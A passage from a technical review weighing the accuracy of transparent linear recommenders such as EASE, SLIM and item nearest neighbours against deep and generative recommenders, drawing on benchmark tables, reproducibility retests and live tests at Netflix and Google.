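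An engineer could use such a list to see roughly what the model has learned. But the topics are not the reasons for a recommendation, because TEA still computes scores from the pairwise weights. The researchers' measure of topic quality is higher when the items within a topic occur together and the topics differ from one another, but it does not show how much of any score a topic accounts for. Some topics are also based on very few people. In a sample of up to 5,000 Amazon book buyers, the effective number of users behind a topic of *Women's Murder Club* novels was about eight.

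### The 2019 results and the cost of simpler weights

Steck tested EASE on three large datasets, using a set-up from Liang and colleagues in which the test users are people the model never saw in training. All the models received only the interaction matrix. The scores below are NDCG@100, and the deep model is Liang and colleagues' variational autoencoder, the best of the deep models in the comparison:

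| | MovieLens 20M | Netflix | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| SLIM | 0.401 | 0.379 | did not finish |
| EASE, negative weights set to zero | 0.402 | 0.373 | 0.379 |
| EASE | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.389 |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.316 |
| **Accuracy gap (deep − EASE)** | **+0.006** | **−0.007** | **−0.073** |

EASE scored slightly lower than the deep model on MovieLens, slightly higher on Netflix, and much higher on songs. Steck took the other models' scores from Liang and colleagues' paper, so the table compares EASE with the deep models of 2018 as their designers had tuned them. EASE took under two minutes to train on the Netflix data, where the search for good SLIM settings had taken about two weeks.

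Steck suggests that the songs result is related to popularity. A list of the most popular items does reasonably well on MovieLens and very badly on songs, so a good song recommender has to find songs that suit the particular listener. The deep autoencoder compresses each user's history into 200 numbers, which may be too few to represent unusual tastes. EASE has a separate weight for every pair of songs, and it recommended obscure songs more often. It can estimate so many weights because it needs only the co-occurrence counts, which many users can make reliable even if each user has a short history.

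A model without negative weights would be simpler to explain, but in the table, setting EASE's negative weights to zero lowered NDCG@100 by 0.018 on MovieLens, 0.020 on Netflix and 0.010 on songs. These drops may slightly overstate the loss in accuracy, since a model trained from the start without negative weights could adjust its other weights to compensate. SLIM is trained that way, and it scored slightly better than the trimmed EASE on Netflix and about the same on MovieLens.

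Sparsity seems to reduce accuracy much less. SLIM sets most weights to zero, while the trimmed EASE kept 40% of its weights, and their scores were close. In Srisoparp and Ponnoprat's 2026 experiments, a version of SLIM came within 0.002 of EASE in NDCG@10 on all six datasets and scored higher on two. The datasets were small samples, so the result may not hold for a large shop.

Newer sparse models keep the negative weights. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito, 2025) describes two, MRF and SANSA, which use approximate factorization to produce a sparse *B* without computing the full matrix *P*. Engineers adopt them mainly to save memory, but a sparse table also shortens the explanation, because most past items then contribute zero to a given score. Sparsity may also reduce the variety of recommendations. When Onishi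 and colleagues adjusted several linear models to recommend a wider range of items, the adjustment helped SANSA less at high sparsity.

### Linear variants of 2025 and 2026 against deep models

Several recent models keep the item-to-item table and change only how they learn it. One of them, EDLAE, hides random parts of each history during training and learns to restore the hidden items from the visible ones. Guo and colleagues extended it so that training also gives some credit for rebuilding the visible items. They call their method DEQL. It still has an exact solution, and its scores are as readable as those of EASE. These are its NDCG@20 scores, with interactions as the only input:

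| | Best deep model | EASE | DEQL | Accuracy gap (deep − DEQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Books | 0.0468 (SimpleX) | 0.0566 | 0.0613 | −0.0145 |
| Yelp2018 (local businesses) | 0.0609 (SSM) | 0.0552 | 0.0576 | +0.0033 |
| Gowalla (location check-ins) | 0.1571 (SSM) | 0.1467 | 0.1540 | +0.0031 |

DEQL beats the best deep model by 31% on the books dataset. On the other two datasets, a graph neural network called SSM beats DEQL by about 6% and 2%. Using plain EASE as the transparent model instead of DEQL would have roughly doubled SSM's lead on Yelp2018 and more than tripled it on Gowalla, so a fair test needs linear and deep models that are both up to date.

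Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, got a different result on two of the same datasets. They compared EASE with various models, including SVD-AE, a 2024 extension of EASE that keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. The scores are NDCG@10:

| | Best deep model | EASE | SVD-AE | Accuracy gap (deep − SVD-AE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
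| Gowalla | 0.1350 (LightGCN) | 0.1315 | 0.1394 | −0.0044 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0448 (∞-AE) | 0.0455 | 0.0474 | −0.0026 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.3227 (∞-AE) | 0.3190 | 0.3355 | −0.0128 |

∞-AE is mathematically equivalent to a neural autoencoder of infinite width. In Mallea and colleagues' tests, the linear model wins on Gowalla and Yelp2018, where it lost in Guo and colleagues' tests. The two studies use different metrics and data splits, and they also compare different models. Mallea and colleagues did not include SSM or SimpleX, and Guo and colleagues did not include SVD-AE. In any such study, "the best deep model" means only the best of the deep models tested.

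Mallea and colleagues' own models did even better on MovieLens 1M, reaching 0.3371, but they are harder to interpret. One of them, u-EASE, learns weights between users instead of items. Its explanation for a recommendation would be a list of strangers and their weights, which means little to a customer and could reveal what other people bought.

Srisoparp and Ponnoprat split their data by time, so that the models had to predict each user's latest items. The best linear model beat the best of LightGCN, RecVAE and the variational autoencoder on all six datasets, by 0.004 to 0.013 in NDCG@10. On the online-shop data, EASE scored 0.059 and RecVAE 0.046. However, the researchers kept at most 5,000 users and 5,000 items per dataset, which may have put the more flexible deep models at a disadvantage. The deep models also didn't use the order of events.

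Everyone who ran these comparisons was proposing a linear model and had a reason to tune it carefully, so independent retests are a better check.

A readable model can also be easier to correct. EASE tends to favour popular items, and Onishi and colleagues reduced this by multiplying all the weights that lead to each item by one number, larger for less popular items. Engineers can do this after training and update the numbers as popularity changes. On MovieLens 20M, the method increased the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's top 100 by over 280% with no loss of accuracy. Each past item's contribution to a score is still exact, because it is only multiplied by a known number.

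### What linear models cannot do

Memory is the most obvious limit. On Yelp2018, which has 38,048 items, Guo and colleagues needed about 60 GB of memory to train EASE. Training took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while LightGCN took 30 minutes but used only 1 GB of a graphics card's memory. A million items would mean a trillion weights, or 4 TB at four bytes each, and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of items. EASE in its full form therefore can't retrieve from a catalogue of a billion items, though a shop with 20,000 products could run it easily.

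The ELSA model avoids the full table of weights by giving each item an embedding. The weight between two items is the dot product of their embeddings. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ELSA's NDCG@20 was almost the same as EASE's on MovieLens 20M (0.3386 versus 0.3390) but lower on songs (0.3144 versus 0.3261). Each past item's share of a score can still be calculated exactly, but each weight is now a sum over unnamed factors, so ELSA loses some of the transparency that separates EASE from matrix factorization.

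Because the model adds up separate weights, a past item also has the same effect whatever else is in the history. Someone who buys a tent and a baby carrier may want a family camping guide that neither purchase would suggest alone, but a linear model cannot represent that combination. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) mentions an extension of SLIM that captures such higher-order relationships, but each combination needs its own weights, which makes the table even larger.

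The basic models also ignore the order of events, so a customer who bought a phone and then a case gets the same scores as one who bought the case first. This matters most when order carries a lot of information, as in the datasets where SASRec beat EASE in Grishina and colleagues' rankings.

The model can score items for new users as soon as they have clicked on something, without retraining. New items are a bigger problem. If nobody has bought item D, its row and column in *G* contain only zeros, so every weight to and from D is zero. D then scores 0 for everyone, however well its description matches their tastes. *The Frontier of Autoencoder-Based Recommender Systems* (Spišák and Vančura, 2024), a lecture on these models, has separate parts on huge datasets, item information and new items.

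In *LLM-Enhanced Linear Autoencoders for Recommendation*, Moon, Park and Lee (2025) add item text such as titles, brands and descriptions to a linear model, using a language model to represent its meaning. This gives the linear model more information about items with few clicks. A person can still see how much each past item counted, but if a weight depends on how a language model represents two product descriptions, they can no longer trace that weight back to what customers did.

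## Retests of deep recommenders against simpler ones

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) is the best-known independent retest of deep recommenders. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach found 18 conference papers that proposed such systems and managed to rerun seven. Simple methods could often beat six of the seven.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), an extended version, covers 26 papers from six leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. The team could rerun 12 of them. In eight of those, simple heuristics such as nearest neighbours did better than the deep model. When the team added SLIM, EASE and matrix factorization to the comparison, only one deep model still clearly outperformed the simpler methods, and only on one dataset. How the other 14 would have done is unknown because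 their code or data was missing or unusable. For ten of them, the team's emails got no reply.

### How the retest worked

For each paper, the team used the original code, data and metrics, and the original split into training and test data where it was available. The team therefore tested each deep model under conditions its designers had chosen. It added up to 13 older or simpler methods and tuned each with an automatic search that tried 50 combinations of settings. The search picked the first 15 at random and used the results so far to choose the rest. The team kept the published settings for every deep model except SpectralCF.

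Tuning can matter a lot even for nearest neighbours. One setting is a "shrink term" *h*, which the team added to the denominator of the cosine similarity. Suppose that one customer bought two obscure books and nobody else bought either. Without *h*, their similarity is 1/1 = 1, the highest possible, on the evidence of a single person. With *h* = 10, it is 1/11 = 0.09. For two popular books with 400 buyers each and 200 in common, the same change only lowers the similarity from 0.50 to 0.49. The designers of Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a deep model from 2018, had compared it with item nearest neighbours that had no shrink term. These are the NDCG@10 scores from the 2019 retest, with interactions as the only input:

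| | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.1535 | 0.1411 | 0.4547 |
| Item nearest neighbours | 0.7187 | 0.5542 | 0.3343 |
| RP³β | 0.7347 | 0.5571 | 0.3103 |
| CMN (deep) | 0.6942 | 0.5430 | 0.3592 |
| **Accuracy gap (deep − best transparent)** | **−0.0405** | **−0.0141** | **−0.0955** |

RP³β simulates a random walk from the user to a past item, then to another user who has that item, then to another of that second user's items. It also lowers the scores of popular items. The method amounts to another table of item-to-item weights, so its scores are as readable as those of nearest neighbours.

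On Epinions, giving everyone the same list works better than any of the personalised methods tested, because a few items attract much of the activity. CMN recommended items that were 8% to 25% more popular than those from the other personalised methods, which may be why it came second. A dataset like this is a poor test of how well a model learns individual tastes.

The team also found mistakes in the original experiments. In seven of the 12 papers, the designers had used the test data to decide how many passes to make over the training data, or had reported the best test score from any pass. Accuracy fluctuates from one pass to the next, so choosing the best score makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new users.

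Two apparent successes came from unusual test data. A model called DELF did well on a music dataset in which more than half of the test items never appeared in the training data. Its score was high because it tended to rank those items at the top, although it could have learned nothing about them. When the team left them out, DELF fell behind the simpler models. SpectralCF was competitive only on the one dataset whose split its designers had shared. The popular items in that split's test data differed sharply from those in its training data. On a new random split, SpectralCF did worse than a list of the most popular items.

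### Was the tuning fair?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made 50 attempts to find good settings for each baseline but tuned only one of the deep models. They consider this appropriate because the deep models' designers had already reported the best settings for the same data and metrics. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the team used its own rule for when to stop training, and settings that suit one stopping rule may not suit another. The team also couldn't exactly reproduce the published numbers for three of the 12 models. In 2019, they planned to retune the deep models later, but the 2021 version still relied on the published settings.

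The retest is strong evidence that the published claims of progress were mostly wrong, but weaker evidence about how accurate the same designs could be with equal effort.

Equal tuning effort would have taken a great deal of computing time. Deep Matrix Factorization, one of the 12, took almost five days to train on MovieLens 1M. Fifty attempts would have taken nearly 250 days, about as long as the 253 days of computing time the whole study used to fit 41,000 models. EASE trained on the same data in about 12 seconds, so 50 attempts would take ten minutes. This difference matters to engineers as well as researchers, because a team with a fixed budget can search much more thoroughly for good settings of a simple model.

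Liang and colleagues' variational autoencoder did best of the deep models. The retesting team reproduced its results on two of three datasets, and on both it beat every nearest-neighbour method by a wide margin. On one of them it also beat all the other non-neural models, but on the other SLIM had a higher NDCG when tuned for that metric. Steck's comparison of the same autoencoder with EASE also had mixed results. The autoencoder was one of the faster models to train, taking 21 minutes on MovieLens 20M compared with almost two hours for SLIM.

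### Simple models that are not transparent

The result of 11 out of 12 is about simple models, and some of them are not transparent. The team's 13 baselines include two versions of matrix factorization, whose embeddings people can't interpret, and user-based nearest neighbours, which explains a recommendation by listing other users the person doesn't know. For example, ordinary matrix factorization beat Deep Matrix Factorization on every metric on MovieLens 1M. That is a reason to doubt that the extra layers help, but it isn't evidence that a transparent model would do as well.

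Other results favour transparent models. EASE was more accurate than the neural collaborative filter on MovieLens 1M. On a small MovieLens dataset, item nearest neighbours beat the deep model MCRec on every metric, even though MCRec also used information about the films.

According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, a 2020 study by Rendle and colleagues confirmed that the neural collaborative filter couldn't consistently beat simple non-neural models, and showed that a network does not easily learn to compute a dot product. Rendle and co-authors also retested models that predict star ratings, and found that many published between 2015 and 2019 were no better than properly tuned older methods. These studies weaken the case for neural networks on such data, but a win for matrix factorization doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is between transparent and deep-learning recommenders.

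### A short graph heuristic on 14 datasets

The deep models in these retests are now old. Much recent research is on generative recommenders. These give each item a short code, often derived from its description, and predict the next item by generating its code piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (May 2026), Han, Ma and colleagues asked whether the usual benchmarks require such models. They surveyed 94 papers on generative recommendation and found that 86.6% used Amazon review data.

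Their heuristic needs no training of its own. It draws an arrow from one item to another whenever a customer in the training data went directly from the first to the second. To make a recommendation, it starts from the user's last one or two items, follows the arrows for up to three steps, and scores each item it reaches:

score = text similarity to the starting item + 0.5 × *w*

The text similarity is the cosine similarity between language-model embeddings of the two items' descriptions. The bonus *w* applies only to items one step away. If *N* customers made that step, *w* is log(1 + *N*) divided by the value of that logarithm for the most common step from the starting item.

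Suppose someone has just bought a tent. In the training data, seven people went from the tent to a sleeping bag and one to a lantern. Then *w* is 1 for the sleeping bag and log 2/log 8 = 1/3 for the lantern. If the sleeping bag's text similarity to the tent is 0.6 and the lantern's is 0.7, the sleeping bag scores 1.10 and the lantern 0.87, so the sleeping bag ranks first.

Han and colleagues fixed all the settings in advance and used them on every dataset. They call the heuristic competitive on 10 of the 14, which means that it came first or second. It came first on NDCG@10 on only five: the four Amazon review datasets in the main test and H&M. Here are six of the 14, with the better of the heuristic's two versions:

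| NDCG@10 | Best deep model | Heuristic | Deep − heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Sports | 0.0210 (LightGCN) | 0.0290 | −0.0080 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.0301 (CoFiRec) | 0.0434 | −0.0133 |
| H&M (clothing) | 0.0617 (LETTER) | 0.0870 | −0.0253 |
| Goodreads Children (books) | 0.1614 (LETTER) | 0.1246 | +0.0368 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.1421 (SASRec) | 0.0939 | +0.0482 |
| MIND (news) | 0.1387 (SR-GNN) | 0.0551 | +0.0836 |

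The heuristic came second on Goodreads Children, so that counts as one of the ten competitive results, but the heuristic was still 23% behind the generative model LETTER. On MIND, the best deep model scored two and a half times as high as the heuristic.

These scores come from hiding each user's last item and asking the model to predict it, which lets the model train on what other people did after the moment it is predicting. Han and colleagues repeated the test on six datasets, using the same cut-off date for all users in a dataset. The heuristic had the highest recall on five, and MovieLens 1M was again the exception.

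### The shortcuts, and what happens without them

Han and colleagues attribute the heuristic's success to three properties of the data. First, few different items follow any given item. In Amazon's beauty data, the average item leads directly to only 9.5 others out of 12,101, yet 57% of the hidden items are within three steps of the user's last purchase. Second, consecutive items have similar descriptions. Third, older history hardly matters. SASRec scored 0.0331 on the beauty data with the full history and 0.0333 with only the most recent item.

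The heuristic does worse where these properties are weak. In MovieLens 1M, the average film is followed by 79 different films across users' histories, and SASRec loses much of its accuracy if it sees only the last film. Using more of a user's history also improves accuracy on the news data. On Yelp, few different items follow each item, but item descriptions predict the next item poorly. Ranking by text similarity alone gave an NDCG@10 of 0.0003, and the heuristic trailed the best deep model by 0.0098 to 0.0154.

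This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Han and colleagues compared datasets that differ in many ways instead of weakening one property at a time. They also attribute success on H&M to similar descriptions, although an average item there leads to 187 others. With three possible shortcuts and no fixed threshold for any of them, it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

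The comparison of individual predictions is more convincing. The heuristic and the deep models often succeeded for different users, and the deep models did better when the right item was more than three steps away. Two models can therefore have almost the same average score while one finds items that the other can't. A tie on one of these benchmarks doesn't show that the deep model has learned nothing extra, because easy cases may dominate the benchmark.

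The heuristic is also only partly transparent. Anyone can check that seven people bought a sleeping bag after the tent, but the embeddings don't explain why the two descriptions have a similarity of 0.6. Han and colleagues got similar results with a second language model. A readable version could count shared categories or brands instead of comparing embeddings, though it might be less accurate.

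### Generative recommenders beside older models

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?*, tested whether a system needs to run a language model each time it makes a recommendation. Their replacement, LIME-Rec, adds three weighted scores: one from SASRec, one from counts of items that occur together, and one from text embeddings computed in advance. A small linear formula sets the weight of each score for each user. The study used three of the same Amazon datasets as Han and colleagues, with the same numbers of users and items, so comparing the two sets of Recall@10 scores is informative. Each user has one hidden item, so Recall@10 is the same as the hit ratio.

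| Recall@10 | Tested by | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph heuristic | Han and colleagues | 0.0785 | 0.0944 | 0.0466 |
| SASRec | Han and colleagues | 0.0621 | 0.0741 | 0.0323 |
| SASRec | Chen and colleagues | 0.0740 | 0.0739 | 0.0395 |
| TIGER (generative) | Chen and colleagues | 0.0584 | 0.0545 | 0.0380 |
| GRAM (generative) | Chen and colleagues | 0.0890 | 0.0956 | 0.0551 |
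| LIME-Rec | Chen and colleagues | 0.1002 | 0.1101 | 0.0565 |

SASRec, which dates from 2018, beat the generative model TIGER on all three datasets but lost to the newer GRAM. GRAM, which Han and colleagues did not include, also had higher recall than the graph heuristic. The two set-ups differ in details such as how much history the models saw, and on two of the three datasets SASRec's recall was about 20% higher in Chen and colleagues' tests than in Han and colleagues', so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Still, the heuristic's lead on the Amazon data might have shrunk or disappeared against a stronger set of deep models. The choice of competitors can make a simple model look better than it is, as it did for deep models before 2019.

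LIME-Rec had higher average recall than GRAM on all three datasets, although its lead on Sports was too small to be statistically clear. On Yelp it scored lower than GRAM, 0.0608 to 0.0687. It also did worse for Sports customers with long histories. Among those with more than 20 past interactions, the researchers could not rule out a shortfall of over 40%, though they chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

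Chen and colleagues also tested language models that choose and combine the results of recommendation tools. For 1,000 beauty-product customers, the best language model had a recall of 0.096, while a small trained formula using the same candidates and scores had a recall of 0.112. However, the language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and were given item numbers instead of names. Adding titles, brands and categories raised one model's recall from 0.054 to 0.075.

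LIME-Rec is still not transparent. A person can read how much weight each of its three scores received, but one score comes from a transformer and another from text embeddings that people can't read. The experiment shows that an engineer can sometimes avoid the cost of running a language model, which is a separate benefit from transparency.

SASRec also did well in *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They write that it outperformed every existing recommender based on a language model, but in their results SASRec led on only one of the three datasets. On toys, its NDCG@10 was 0.0247, against 0.0186 for the best of the four existing language-model systems in the main comparison. One of those systems, MSL, beat SASRec on sports goods (0.0272 to 0.0232) and office products (0.0547 to 0.0524). SASRec was far ahead of TIGER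 and LETTER, but those two had to build their item codes from titles alone. When SASRec's predictions were added to MSL's training, MSL did better than SASRec and the original MSL on all three datasets.

The same tests show that scores depend heavily on how the data is split. LightGCN scored 0.0009 on Lin and colleagues' toys data but 0.0532 on Han and colleagues', where it was the best deep model. Lin and colleagues split a later release of the data by time, which left many users and items in the test set that the models had never seen, and LightGCN handles these poorly.

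The main results of these three papers include neither EASE nor ordinary item nearest neighbours as a competitor, so they say little about the accuracy gap. The closest comparison comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beam*, who fitted a linear item-to-item table, gave recent items more weight, and adjusted the scores of new products. They intended it as an add-on to a generative recommender, but also tested each part alone. The scores are NDCG@10:

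| | Beauty | Tools | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear table alone | 0.0116 | 0.0179 | 0.0064 |
| Generative model alone | 0.0112 | 0.0185 | 0.0079 |
| Generative − linear | −0.0004 | +0.0006 | +0.0015 |
| Both combined | 0.0154 | 0.0281 | 0.0103 |

On beauty products and tools, the generative model and the linear table differed by less than the variation between training runs. On toys, the generative model had a clear lead. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings for the combined system, so either part might do better with its own tuning. The combination beat the better part by 30% to 52%, even where the two were tied, so each had evidently learned something the other had not. A company that used only the linear table would give up that improvement, because adding the generative model would make the ranker no longer transparent.

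### A claimed trade-off based on three models

Alohali (2026), in *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems*, argues for an inherent trade-off, the "Recommender's Trilemma", between accuracy, resistance to manipulation, and explainability. The evidence comes from three models on Amazon electronics reviews:

| | Input | Hit ratio at 10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
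| NeuMF (neural collaborative filter) | Interactions | 0.2359 | 0.1258 |
| SVD (matrix factorization) | Ratings | 0.1549 | 0.0753 |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | Review text | 0.0211 | 0.0125 |

TF-IDF is the only transparent model, and its NDCG@10 is a tenth of NeuMF's. But it matches the words in reviews and doesn't learn from patterns across customers, so the difference of 0.1133 reflects the input as well as the type of model. Alohali defends comparing such different models as a way to show that the tension occurs across model families, which would work if the families had received the same information. EASE and item nearest neighbours are transparent models that use interactions, and either could have been included. EASE beat NeuMF on MovieLens 1M in the 2021 retest. SVD also ran with standard settings, so this comparison repeats the problem of untuned baselines.

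The tests of the other two parts of the trilemma have similar problems. To test resistance to manipulation, Alohali attacked TF-IDF by swapping words in reviews and the other two models by adding 20 fake customers to the data, so the results aren't comparable. To test explanations, Alohali checked whether LIME, a post-hoc method, produced the same keywords before and after an attack. Alohali acknowledges that LIME can be unstable even without an attack, and a transparent model doesn't need it. NeuMF was also both more accurate than TF-IDF and more consistent in its explanations, which conflicts with a simple trade-off.

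Alohali also states the trilemma as a formula, in which the sum of accuracy, robustness and explainability can't exceed a limit *C* that depends on the available resources:

accuracy + robustness + explainability ≤ *C*

Alohali's formula limits the sum of three quantities to *C*. If each quantity has a maximum of 1, the formula always holds for *C* = 3, even if one model achieves all three maximums. There is a trade-off only if *C* is lower than the sum of the best scores that separate models could reach, and Alohali doesn't estimate *C*. Alohali concedes that the formula is a conjecture that the experiments can't prove. Even testing accuracy against transparency alone would require comparing well-tuned transparent and deep models with the same inputs on many datasets.

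## Where deep recommenders gain accuracy

*Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes what engineers at Netflix learned from using deep models. The team included the designers of EASE and of the variational autoencoder, so it knew how to tune both linear and deep models. When the models received only the interaction matrix, deep learning brought no significant improvement over well-tuned simpler methods, as in the academic retests. Deep models did much better once the engineers added other kinds of information, such as the time of viewing.

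The evidence from Netflix is the company's own account and includes few numbers. The simpler methods in its comparison also included matrix factorization, so the comparison doesn't show how transparent models in particular performed. Netflix uses a different algorithm for each part of its homepage, and its engineers found that no single method was best for all of them.

### Why extra layers add little to click data

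Steck and colleagues found that, on interaction data, networks with only one to three hidden layers were usually the most accurate. A recommender starts from item identities, such as the fact that someone watched *Alien*, so it has no low-level features to work out, whereas a network that classifies photographs starts from pixels and needs many layers to work out edges, shapes and finally objects.

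The model still has to learn an embedding for each user and item and then combine them. Multiplying the two embeddings directly is much more efficient than training several layers to imitate multiplication. To measure how hard the imitation is, Rendle and colleagues generated random user and item embeddings, set the true score of each pair to the dot product plus some noise, and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict it. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the network had about 11.5 million training examples, but its typical error was still more than 0.02 higher than that of the dot product. They matched the scale to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict star ratings in which entrants took about a year to reduce the error by 0.01.

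### Offline gains that disappeared in live tests

At Netflix, some deep models that scored much higher on recorded data did no better in A/B tests with users, and in rare cases they did worse.

Netflix wants its members to be satisfied over the long term, but that is hard to measure, so engineers train models to predict something they can measure sooner, such as plays. Steck and colleagues point out that a powerful model is better at solving whatever problem it is given, even if it is the wrong one. If people often start a certain kind of show and give up after ten minutes, a flexible model can learn this pattern precisely and recommend more of those shows, while a simpler model may miss the pattern and do less harm.

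Recorded data are also biased towards whatever an earlier system showed prominently. A common correction gives some training examples more weight than others, but this works less well with powerful deep models. The data may also be too limited to reveal that a model serves most members well but a minority badly.

The engineers revised both their metrics and their models over a series of live tests. They added some randomness to the recommendations to collect less biased data, and they trained on videos that members found through search. Deep learning eventually produced large improvements in live tests too, although the article doesn't give their size. A deep model's higher accuracy on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of what users would lose if a company switched to a transparent model.

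### The order and timing of events

The interaction matrix doesn't record when each interaction happened. Netflix found that an unordered set of watched videos was enough for some tasks, because people's long-term tastes are fairly stable. Other tasks clearly benefited from order, and for these the engineers tried recurrent neural networks, transformers and n-gram models, which count what follows a given run of items. Order can matter even more to a shop that can't identify its visitors, because it knows only which items they have viewed so far.

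An n-gram model is transparent, since anyone can check how many people watched one film after another, but its size is a problem. With 20,000 items, a table of what follows each pair of items has 8 trillion cells, nearly all of them empty. A transformer avoids this problem by using embeddings, which let it treat similar histories alike. A smaller transparent option is a linear item-to-item table that gives recent items more weight, like the one Zhao and colleagues tested.

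Netflix members watch more children's videos in the afternoon and more horror films before Halloween. A linear model with one weight for the hour can't represent an afternoon peak, because it can only make children's videos steadily more or less likely as the day goes on. Engineers usually divide time into buckets and learn an embedding for each, but a model can't learn an embedding for a week that hasn't happened yet. In the Netflix article, Steck and colleagues instead gave a sequence model the exact time of each past play and the current time. Using continuous time instead of buckets improved the offline ranking results by more than 30 percentage points.

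The model reportedly became harder to explain. Such models are also retrained regularly, because the current time is always later than any time in the training data.

The experiment was about how to represent time in a deep model, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap. A transparent model could use the same timestamps through features people define, such as the hour of the day or the number of days since each past viewing. If a film's weight halved every 30 days, a film watched 60 days ago would count a quarter as much as one watched today, and anyone could check the arithmetic. The article reports no test of such a model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a transparent model would capture.

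Time buckets can work well in some designs. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix transformer that records past actions in time buckets. Its recommendations responded quickly to what a member had just done, and the effect of that action faded after a day or two.

Using time also improves accuracy on public data. In tests on three datasets, *FuXi-Linear* (2026) found that models that used time effectively consistently beat SASRec, which uses only the order of items. ("Linear" refers to a form of attention that needs less computation, not to a readable formula.) But one model that received timestamps did no better than models without them, so timestamps help only if the model's design can use them.

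### Combinations of features

A large platform may know a user's country, device and installed apps, the time of day, and dozens of facts about each item. Logistic regression is the standard transparent way to combine them. It adds up one weight for each feature that applies and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−total</sup>)

Engineers represent combinations by adding crosses, features that apply only when two conditions are both true. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who has installed Netflix and is now looking at the music app Pandora. Suppose the starting total is −3, this cross adds 0.8, and a cross for music apps in the evening adds 0.2. The total is then −2, so the probability of an install is 12%, and an engineer can see where each part of the total came from.

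A cross has no useful weight if the combination never occurred in the training data. Engineers can use a broader cross, such as "has a video app and is looking at a music app", but they have to design it by hand. A network with embeddings can score new combinations without hand-designed crosses, but it can also generalise too far and recommend irrelevant items to people with unusual tastes. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression and a network together and added their outputs, a design they called Wide & Deep.

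They tested it on Google's app store against the existing ranker, a highly optimized logistic regression with many crosses. All the models used the same features. Each was shown to a random 1% of users, and the live test lasted three weeks:

| | Offline AUC | Change in app installs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with crosses | 0.726 | baseline |
| Network alone | 0.722 | +2.9% |
| Wide & Deep | 0.728 | +3.9% |

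Cheng and colleagues report a rare live comparison between deep models and a well-tuned transparent one. Their model combining a neural network with logistic regression beat logistic regression alone by only 0.002 in AUC, but led to 3.9% more installs. The network alone had a lower AUC than the logistic regression and still did better with live users, whereas Netflix had seen offline gains that did not carry over to live use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a live system can recommend new things and learn from the responses, which fixed recorded data doesn't allow.

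Without crosses, logistic regression does much worse. *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2020) compared 24 models on two large sets of advertising data, with an average of 73 tuning runs per model. These are AUC scores from one of its two settings:

| | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no crosses | 0.7934 | 0.7775 |
| Factorization machine | 0.8086 | 0.7887 |
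| Best deep model (ONN) | 0.8148 | 0.7992 |
| **Accuracy gap (deep − logistic regression)** | **+0.0214** | **+0.0217** |

The benchmark treats a difference of 0.001 as practically significant for a company with many users, so these gaps are large. A factorization machine gives each feature an embedding and adds a dot product for every pair of features. It isn't transparent, but it has no hidden layers. It closed 71% of the gap on Criteo and 52% on Avazu, so much of the deep models' advantage came from combining features in pairs. A transparent model can also do this if it is given the right feature crosses. After careful tuning, the deep designs all scored about the same.

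The accuracy gap varies between datasets. In *DeepFM* (2018), a plain network beat logistic regression by only 0.0009 in AUC on a company's own data, although the paper's best hybrid model led by at least 0.007. On Criteo, the plain network led by 0.0056 when the data was split randomly and by 0.0176 when it was split sequentially.

Good feature crosses are hard to find. The 39 columns in the Criteo dataset form only 741 pairs, but they contain over 5 million distinct values, which form trillions of possible pairs. *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) notes that engineers often have to choose crosses by hand or search exhaustively, and proposes a network that forms them automatically. Additive models are a transparent alternative. They learn a readable curve or table for each feature or pair of features. Combinations of three or more features are harder to represent in any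 readable form, and Steck and colleagues found that deep models could learn useful ones without anyone specifying them.

YouTube's engineers also measured how much hidden layers improved a ranker with many features. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), their error measure fell from 41.6% with no hidden layers to 35.8% with one layer of 1,024 units. The version without hidden layers was a kind of logistic regression, but it wasn't transparent because its inputs included embeddings.

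### Images and text

A linear model can do little with the raw pixels of a photograph, because the meaning of one pixel depends on those around it. Neural networks can turn images, video and text into embeddings that a recommender can use. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a shared store of these embeddings that many of the company's models use. GenPage combines an embedding learned from viewing with one based on a title's synopsis, cast, transcript and video. This lets it recommend a new title before anyone has watched it, which EASE can't do.

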